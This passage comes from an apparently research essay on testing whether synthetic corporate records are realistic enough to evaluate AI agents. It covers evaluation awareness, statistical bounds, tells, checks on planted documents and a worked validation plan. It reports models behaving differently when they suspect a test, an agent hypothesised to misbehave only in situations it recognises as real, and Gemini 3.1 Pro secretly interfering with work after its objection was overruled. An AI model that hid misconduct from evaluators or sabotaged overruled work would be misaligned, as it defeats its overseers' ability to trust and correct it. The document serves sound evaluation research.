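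A model can also behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes scenarios that measure how readily a model takes severely harmful actions after concluding this. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to take such actions than the earlier Mythos 5. A more realistic corpus might therefore reduce this kind of misconduct while increasing the kind that models hide from evaluators. If the two effects were equally large, the overall violation rate would not change, which is another reason to measure each kind of violation separately.

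The practical consequences can be serious even without agreement on the direction of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Rare behaviors, new models and the need for real data

Even the ideal experiment would work poorly for rare behaviors, which include many of the most harmful ones. A 5-point margin is useless for a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of runs, since the rate could increase fiftyfold and stay within the margin. The evaluator would need to test the ratio of the two rates instead. Showing that the rates are within a factor of two of each other, with an 80% chance of success if they are equal, takes about 36 occurrences on each corpus, or about 36,000 runs per corpus at a rate of 0.1%.

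If the behavior never occurs in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI states that in its experiments, Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Evaluators can make rare behaviors more likely, for example with more tempting tasks, but then they have to show that the temptation works equally well on both corpora.

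A result for one model may not hold for another. For example, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 reacted in opposite ways to similar revisions. A new model may also have tools that let it reach records earlier agents never opened.

An agent working on the real corpus is still being tested. If the instructions or tools reveal this, the agent may behave well on both corpora but differently in real use. The experiment would then correctly find that exchanging the corpus makes no difference, but neither result would predict the agent's behavior there. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can adapt its behavior to anything correlated with being tested, including the structure of its prompts. The paper distinguishes accidental dependence on such cues from strategic dependence, in which a model pursues different objectives in tests and in use, and argues that a finite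 set of behavioral tests cannot rule out the strategic kind. Comparing test results with behavior after release, as OpenAI did, partly addresses this problem, but only for behaviors that someone can detect in real use.

Finally, the experiment requires real records, and people build synthetic ones because real ones are unavailable to them. A company that has real records could run the experiment privately and publish only the violation rates, much as OpenAI published rates without releasing conversations. It could then release the synthetic corpus. Sheahan and Carroll similarly recommend that AI companies check public chat datasets against their private records. Buyers of failed companies' archives could do the same with office documents.

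Researchers without such access could use the Avocado emails as a modest set of real data for tasks that need only a mailbox, with the Enron emails as the second real company. However, agents may recognize Enron, and neither collection could test behavior that depends on support tickets or chat. A good result would also apply only to an imitation of one particular company. Researchers who used the same generator to invent a hospital or a bank would have to assume that it imitates those equally well, and they would need real records from a hospital or a bank to check.

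## What a result from one method implies for the others

Most evaluators can't run an agent on real records, so they want to predict its behavior from easier tests with raters, classifiers and judges. The only firm result connecting these tests to behavior is that the rate of any behavior can differ between real and synthetic data by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of what the agent reads in each.

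### The bound on behavioral difference

Let P be the distribution of what an agent reads when it works on real records, and Q the distribution of what it reads when it works on synthetic ones. Let g(x) be the probability that the agent leaks confidential data after reading x. The same agent has the same g in both cases, so the difference between its two leak rates is

Σ g(x) · (P(x) − Q(x)),

summed over everything it could read. Each g(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if the agent always leaks after reading texts that are more common in the real data, and never after reading any others. The rates then differ by P(A) − Q(A), where A is the set of texts that are more common in the real data. That is the total variation distance (TV), so

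|leak rate on real data − leak rate on synthetic data| ≤ TV(P, Q).

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the same result for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so the result covers scores as well as rates. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states the more general rule that processing two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. If an agent searches, it chooses what it reads, so P and Q should describe the whole corpora and the software that serves them.

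If an evaluator knew that the distance was 0.03, a leak rate of 20% on synthetic data would mean a rate between 17% and 23% on real data. The guarantee is much weaker for rare behaviors, since a rate of 0.1% on synthetic data could correspond to a rate as high as 3.1% on real data.

The online essay *Deployment Awareness* describes how an agent could exploit a small distance between real and synthetic data. The agent might recognize 1% of real situations as real, because they contain details that would be very hard to fake, and misbehave only in those. It would pass every test without recognizing any of them as tests, and the distance could be as low as 0.01. Evaluators mostly look for signs that synthetic records are fake, but this agent relies on signs that real records are genuine, such as a kind of email that the generator never writes.

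*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses information theory to derive a related limit. If an agent's observations carry I nats (natural-log units) of information about whether it is in a test, its behavior in tests and in real use can differ by at most √(2I). A hundredth of a bit, or about 0.007 nats, would allow a difference of up to about 12 percentage points.

These limits rarely help, because an evaluator would have to show that the distance is small, and discriminators only show that it is at least a certain size. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a score based on limited features may detect a poor generator but "cannot certify that it is good". Suppose that, for a set of items, the results from raters imply a distance of at least 0.05, those from a language-model judge at least 0.20 and those from a classifier at least 0.40. These results don't conflict,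 since all three are true if the distance is at least 0.40. It could be as high as 1, in which case the bound allows any difference in behavior.

The bound is more useful for inferring a minimum distance from a difference in agent behavior. If an agent leaks data in 35% of runs on real records and 15% on synthetic ones, and the gap is not due to chance, the distance is at least 0.20. A classifier that found no difference must have missed something that affected the agent.

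An evaluator can put an upper bound on the distance between coarser descriptions of the data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts test tasks and real tasks into categories fixed in advance, and estimates the distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share. The overall leak rates on test and real tasks can then differ by at most this distance plus the largest difference in leak rates within any category. For example, if the distance over eight kinds of request is 0.05 and leak rates differ by at most 10 percentage points within each kind, the overall rates differ by at most 15 points. But the evaluator would need real records to establish the 10-point limit.

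### How small differences accumulate

The bound applies to everything the agent reads while working, which may be hundreds of documents. The following example treats them as independent for simplicity. One generator leaves a mark, such as an unfilled template field, in 2% of its documents, and the mark never occurs in real ones. Another uses a common phrase in 52% of its documents, compared with 50% of real ones. In both cases, the distance for a single document is 0.02.

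Over n documents, the distance for the mark is the chance that at least one document contains it, which is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For the phrase, the best judge counts the documents that contain it, and the distance is approximately 2Φ(0.02√n) − 1 once n is more than a few.

| Documents read | Distance, mark in 2% against 0% | Distance, phrase in 52% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
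| 50 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

After 200 documents, the best judge would be right 99% of the time about the first generator and 61% of the time about the second. The phrase would become as revealing as the mark is after 200 documents only after about 13,500.

The distance for single documents is therefore a poor guide to the distance for a mailbox. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that, up to constant factors, the distance over many independent items lies between the square root of the sum of the squared single-item distances and their plain sum, with a maximum of 1. For 200 documents at 0.02 each, that range is about 0.28 to 1.

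Kontorovich had already proved that no formula based only on single-item distances can do much better. His proof compares a rare mark with a small shift in a probability around one half, as in the table. For 200 documents with a single-document distance of 0.005, the mark gives an overall distance of 0.63, while the shift gives at most 0.07.

Tests on single items can't show that a corpus is realistic, because they can miss a rare flaw. Suppose a mark appears only in synthetic documents, and so rarely that a rater who called every marked document synthetic and every other document real would be right 51% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 51% from guessing takes about 15,000 judgments, so a study of ordinary size would probably conclude that people can't tell the difference. Yet an agent that read 200 documents would almost certainly come across the mark.

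A program can search every document for a mark only if someone has already thought of that mark. For a known mark to add no more than 0.05 to the distance over 200 documents, it must occur in fewer than one document in 3,900. An evaluator who checks this by sampling would have to read about 11,700 documents without finding the mark.

Documents in a real mailbox aren't independent, which can make detection harder or easier. If all the marks are in a few threads, most agents will never see one. But dependence can create differences that appear only across documents, such as a ticket and an email that give different dates for the same event.

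Differences between real companies also accumulate, so a judge who read 200 documents from each of two real companies could probably tell them apart almost perfectly by their products, names and habits. A small distance from a real mailbox, measured over the whole mailbox, is therefore an unrealistic goal for an invented company. A more sensible goal is to find features that no real company has and test whether they affect the agent.

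### Tells that don't change behavior

The bound gives the largest possible difference in behavior, but the actual difference can be zero even when the distance is 1. If synthetic documents differed from real ones only in ending with an extra space, a simple program could identify them with certainty, but an agent that ignored the space would behave as it does on real data.

If a detail in the corpus makes an agent suspect that it is being tested, the detail matters only if the agent acts on that suspicion. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognizing an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it.

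*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a large gap between how well models recognize a test and how often they say so. The researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the best version of the probe separated questions in an honesty test from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers showed it. The probe may partly have detected other differences between the two sets of prompts. The study did not measure how well the models behaved.

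*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. In one scenario, Slack messages from an invented AI project show the agent objecting to an experiment and the project lead overruling it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. The rates are similar, but the difference between them has a margin of error of about 44 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than the other models did, and the researchers can't rule out that its suspicion and its sabotage have a common cause.

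Kissane and colleagues also found no significant change in cheating when they made audits more realistic. By contrast, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), directly altering models' internal test awareness significantly changed their safety behavior, and the effect differed between models. A tell that doesn't affect one agent's behavior may therefore affect another's.

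Evaluators don't need real data to check whether a known tell is harmless. They can make two versions of the synthetic corpus, one with the tell and one without, and run an equivalence test on the agent's behavior. Exaggerating the tell makes the test more sensitive, for example by putting it in 20% of documents instead of 2%. If the agent still behaves the same, the original tell is probably harmless for that agent and those tasks. The check needs as many runs as a comparison with real data, and it doesn't cover tells that nobody has found.

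A tell is especially damaging if it points to the right answer. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated background traffic in a widely known test of network attack detectors with real traffic from a university server. They found signs that the simulation had artifacts that could let a program detect some attacks. Similarly, an odd footer on a synthetic company's documents would help an agent find the suspicious one if only that document lacked it, but not if every document had it.

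### Checking planted documents

In one demonstration in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model processes all the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Scenarios like this often depend on a few documents. In a fraud scenario by Lynch and colleagues, an agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. The evidence includes a spreadsheet line showing a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a note in which a lawyer tells him not to notify investors until she has approved the figures.

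The contents of a single file can determine how a model behaves. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a scenario where Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs after reading a legal review that mentioned surveillance. Replacing the file's contents with mundane text reduced the rate to 0%.

Tests based on random samples usually miss planted documents. If 5 documents out of 10,000 are planted, a sample of 400 has an 18% chance of containing any of them, but the agent will probably read all five because its task leads to them. The background documents can therefore pass every test while the planted ones stand out, perhaps because a different model wrote them, nobody replied to them or their identification numbers are out of sequence.

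Security researchers have a similar problem with decoy files, which organizations plant to catch intruders. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues define a test in which an adversary tries to tell a decoy from a random authentic document. With a perfect decoy, the adversary is right half the time. They distinguish this believability from how enticing a file is and how easily an intruder comes across it. For their purposes, believability may matter less than enticement, because opening the file can be enough to trigger the alarm. Believability matters more in a test of conduct, where the agent decides what to do after reading the document. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) noted that researchers had not widely addressed the realism of full documents.

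In a synthetic company, an evaluator can hide each planted document among ordinary ones:

1. Draw 19 ordinary documents of the same type, with similar lengths and dates, from the synthetic background.
2. Shuffle them with the planted document and show all 20 to a judge, including the metadata an agent would see.
3. Tell the judge that a tester added one of them, without describing the test, and ask which one and why.
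4. Repeat with other ordinary documents and in other orders.
5. Do the same with a harmless version of the planted document, made in the same way but with mundane contents.

A judge who guesses will find the planted document 5% of the time. If the judge finds the harmless version more often than that, the writing or metadata gives it away, and the builder can correct this. If the judge beats 5% only on the original version, its subject gives it away. The builder can't remove the subject, but can add other sensitive matters to the background, such as disputed invoices and staff complaints.

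The judge may look for the document that differs most from the rest, which is appropriate because the check is meant to test whether the planted document stands out. A judge who guesses has only about a 3% chance of finding the planted document in ten or more of 100 independent lineups. Repeated lineups with the same document aren't independent, however, so in a scenario with only three planted documents, the check can clearly show that they stand out but can't provide convincing evidence that they don't.

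An implausible plot remains hard to believe even when its documents pass as real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

### A worked validation plan

In this example, which uses invented figures, developers have generated 300,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and documents to represent a year of records at a fictional pump manufacturer with 500 employees. They want to use these records to estimate how often a particular agent sends confidential data to the wrong person during ordinary office work.

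A separate team of evaluators has the Avocado and Enron emails. A real company of similar size has agreed to run the final experiment inside its own systems and release only the violation rates.

Before seeing the corpus, the evaluators write down its purpose, the version of the agent, the real data they will use, the cleaning rules, the tolerances and the number of runs. They withhold some instruments from the developers, who could otherwise tune the generator to them. They run the cheapest checks first, because a fault found early would make the later checks a waste of money.

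| Check | Fixed in advance | Kept from the developers | What the evaluators may claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search every record for contradictions and known tells | The rules, and how many violations are acceptable | A second list of tells from another team | The corpus has no more of the listed faults than the stated limit |
| 2. Compare statistics with real email | The measures and tolerances, including measures that link messages to replies | Half of the measures | The emails match the real ones on these measures, within the tolerances |
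| 3. Train classifiers | The division by thread and author, and the real-versus-real baseline | The held-out real emails and the trained classifiers | These classifiers separate the corpus from real email no better than they separate two real companies |
| 4. Ask people and the agent's own model | The selection of raters, the prompts and the number of judgments | The real items and the prompts | These judges do no better than the stated limit on samples of this size |
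| 5. Hide planted documents among ordinary ones | The size of the lineup and the acceptable detection rate | The lineups and the judge's prompt | This judge rarely finds the planted documents |
| 6. Run the agent on real and synthetic records | The tasks, the outcomes and a margin of 5 points | The tasks | This agent's violation rates on the two sets of records differ by less than 5 points |

Suppose the first check finds tickets that staff closed before anyone opened them. The developers correct the simulator, and the evaluators repeat the check on a newly generated version of the company. The second check then finds no differences beyond the tolerances. It covers only email, because neither real collection contains chats or tickets.

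In the third check, a classifier separates single synthetic emails from Avocado emails 72% of the time, and Enron emails from Avocado emails 75% of the time, so the corpus passes. The evaluators also train a classifier on bundles of 200 emails, about as many documents as the agent reads in one task. This classifier is right nearly 100% of the time in both comparisons. Most of the features it uses are names and products, which also separate the two real companies. But one is an approval code that appears in 2% of the synthetic emails and in neither real collection.

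The developers say that removing the code would require rebuilding part of the simulator. The evaluators therefore make one version of the corpus with the code in 20% of emails and one without it, and run the agent 1,100 times on each. The agent leaks data in 12% of runs with the code and 11% without it, and the 90% interval for the difference is −1 to +3 points. The evaluators can report that the code is a sign that the corpus is synthetic, but that exaggerating its frequency changes this agent's leak rate by less than 5 points.

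The fourth check gives the expected result. In the fifth, the judge finds the planted documents in 31 of 100 lineups and their harmless versions in 6. The judge can recognize the planted documents by their subjects, so the developers add other confidential matters to the background. The detection rate falls to 12%, still above the 10% limit. The evaluators report the check as failed and recommend caution with results that depend on those documents.

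The pump manufacturer has no real counterpart, so for the sixth check the generator imitates the real company instead. The agent attempts each of 200 matched tasks six times on each set of records. It leaks data in 12% of runs on the real records and 13% on the imitation. The 90% interval for the difference, allowing for variation between tasks, is −2 to +4 points, so the rates count as equivalent.

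The evaluators can claim that, on these tasks, the generator reproduced this agent's leak rate at one real company to within 5 points. They can say that the same generator produced the pump manufacturer, but they can't claim the same accuracy for it. If the real company had withdrawn, they could have described how artificial the records look but would have had no basis for predicting a leak rate in real use. The team has to repeat the last three checks and the test of the approval code for each new version of the agent, because those results depend on the agent.
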